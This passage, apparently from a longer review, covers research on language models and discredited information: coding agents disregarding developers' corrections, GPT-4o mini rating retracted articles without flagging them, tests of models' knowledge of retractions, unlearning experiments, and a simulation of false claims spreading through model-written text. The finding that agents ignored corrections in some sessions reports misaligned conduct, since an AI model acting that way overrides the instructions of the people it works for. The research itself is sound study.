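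The two measures aren't directly comparable. The detector can correct a problem only after finding it, so first occurrences count against both groups and dilute the effect. Even so, a reader who saw only the 91% would probably overestimate how much the corrections achieved. The researchers also read a sample of sessions in which the agent did not recover, and found that it had ignored the correction in 37% of them.

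### Disobedience and false belief

One objection to the coding evidence is that it concerns obedience and has little to do with belief updating. An agent that leaves debug files behind may know that the developer wants them gone but give the instruction too little weight, as a person can know a house rule and break it.

The objection is right about many of the cases. Agents without rules failed 68.4% of the checks in TellOnce because their default behavior differed from what one developer wanted, and no earlier claim was involved. Unlike a fact, a preference can also apply to only one task, so TellOnce has to distinguish "be detailed this time" from "from now on, be more detailed". An agent that ignores an old correction may have wrongly concluded that the correction no longer applied.

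Corrections to instructions also count, because the user still needs the agent's behaviour to change. The coding records are good evidence that agents outside the laboratory can acknowledge a correction without acting on it. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent still holds a discredited belief. Better evidence of that would come from the 11.6% of episodes in which the agent misdiagnosed a technical problem, for instance by blaming cached data for a fault in a particular file. Researchers could track what the agent did after the developer named the true cause, and compare it with what an agent did when it had the right diagnosis from the start.

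### Retracted articles in ChatGPT's answers

Scientific journals publish factual claims and publicly record when they withdraw them. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 articles with wide online attention that journals had retracted or others had questioned. They gave GPT-4o mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the article's quality by the standards of the UK's national research assessment.

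None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model gave 190 of the articles fairly high average scores. It mostly criticized the other 27 as weak, and in five cases it called the topic, but not the article, controversial.

Journals had retracted 161 of the articles by the time the model's training data ended in October 2023, so timing explains few of the omissions. The scores are harder to interpret because Thelwall and colleagues didn't rate a matched set of sound articles, so a retraction could have lowered a score somewhat without anyone noticing. The abstract in the prompt also presented the findings as valid, and the model could reasonably have judged quality from that text alone.

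In a second test, the researchers removed the abstract and asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true. They excluded papers withdrawn only for duplication or ethical violations. The model answered positively about two-thirds of the time. According to Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, it called a claim false in only 1% of cases. A retraction may withdraw support for a claim without showing that it is false, so "not established" would often have been the best answer. Still, most of the positive answers gave too much credit to withdrawn evidence.

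### Whether the models knew of the retractions

A model can only use a retraction it has learned of, so Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models directly whether the 161 articles had been retracted. GPT-OSS-120B recognised 29 of them as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%), and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model recognised 19 (12%).

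The models' reports of retractions were too accurate and too consistent with one another to be random guesses. When the models gave a clear answer about articles that no journal had retracted, they wrongly reported a retraction about 0.1% of the time. All three identified the same 14 retracted articles, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have agreed on fewer than one. The models had probably learned something about these articles from overlapping training data.

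The models may not have learned much about the retractions. Their accounts of why an article was retracted were usually partly or entirely wrong. Asked about a famous paper on superconductivity, Gemma referred to fabricated data and irreproducible results, but the journal's notice gave different reasons. The comparison articles also came from ordinary issues of eight journals and had not attracted the same attention, so a model could have identified retracted articles fairly well by flagging sensational findings.

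The negative answers don't prove that the models were unaware of the retractions, either. Models often replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that they checked the prompt instead of recalling what they had learned. Similarly, some models failed to reject a politician's name although they could state the politician's birthplace when asked separately.

For at least a minority of the articles, some models had information about the retraction. For the rest, it is unclear whether the information was missing or the question didn't elicit it. The results also leave this unsettled for GPT-4o mini, which was not among the three models tested. If it had recognised retractions at even the lowest rate among those three, it would have had about 580 chances to mention one while rating the articles, but it never did. A direct test would be to ask one model for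 an article's status and, in a separate conversation, for a rating.

An assistant that searches the web can look up a retraction, which these offline tests did not allow. In the rating task, it would still have to do so unprompted, because the request did not mention retractions.

### Removing a retracted claim

Developers could instead try to remove withdrawn findings from a model's weights, which researchers call *unlearning*. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested it on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained the model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. If training had removed the claims, accuracy should have fallen on both sets.

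The methods adjust the weights to minimise:

E_forget[log p(a | q)] + λ · E_retain[−log p(a | q)]

Here p(a | q) is the probability the model gives to answer a after question q, and E is an average over a set of questions. The first term lowers the probability of the answers to forget. The second, weighted by λ, keeps up the probability of the answers to other questions. *Gradient difference* does this directly, while *negative preference optimisation* treats the unwanted answers as ones that a user rejected. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers after training on the first set, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

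| Model and method | Questions used for forgetting | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| Negative preference | 62.8 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| Negative preference | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

With gradient difference, OLMo lost 43 points on the questions used for training and 6 on the others. It had mostly stopped answering the training questions, and would still have given the claim to a user who asked about it differently. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns more than the underlying claim.

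Two results complicate this. Negative preference optimisation cut Llama's accuracy on both sets, but it also lowered its general knowledge score by nearly 14 points. Llama's 12.8% accuracy on the second set is lower than guessing should produce, since many questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice. Llama had probably learned to avoid the right answer or to stop answering in the required form. Training OLMo to forget the second set by gradient difference lowered its accuracy on the first from 87.9% to 54.9%. Its accuracy on claims from papers that the retracted ones cited also fell by 19 points, so the training seems to have done wider damage.

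Successful removal would not be a complete correction either. A model with a retracted finding removed would stop producing it unprompted, but it could not warn a user who brought it up. To give that warning, the model has to retain the claim and connect it to the retraction, and the models in Thelwall's study mostly failed to make that connection.

### Errors that return through new articles

Changing one model also does not remove the claim from the texts that other models read. Thelwall and colleagues note that researchers continue to cite retracted articles, mostly with approval. Models now write some of the texts that cite these articles.

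In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated this process, so the results come from an experiment, not from real websites. Four models wrote short articles about 12 facts over five rounds. Each writer's material included six items with a false version of the fact and two with the true one. From the third round, one group also received the articles it had written in the previous round, while a comparison group instead received outside items with the same three-to-one ratio of false to true accounts.

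In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when old articles came back and in 85 of 96 when they didn't. Only 14 articles endorsed it, down from 22, because the models more often reported the claim as something other people believed. Counting only endorsements would have made the error seem to be fading, even though the next writer could find it more easily.

The increase came largely from Kimi K2.6, which accounted for six of the seven additional articles. Two of the other three models showed no change. The false claim was also so common in the comparison group that its rate could not have risen much.

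Liu then tried editing the old articles. In one example, a NASA briefing had taken place in Washington, but an old article reported that most posts placed it in Houston. The edit replaced the city with the words "in one location". A model that read the edited version still wrote that most posts placed the event in Houston, because the outside items still named that city. Across the 12 facts, writers repeated the false claim without rejecting it in 35 of 48 articles before the edits and 36 of 48 after. Many of the old articles had needed no edit or had no acceptable one, which weakens the comparison, but even with a perfect edit, each writer would still have seen six false accounts.
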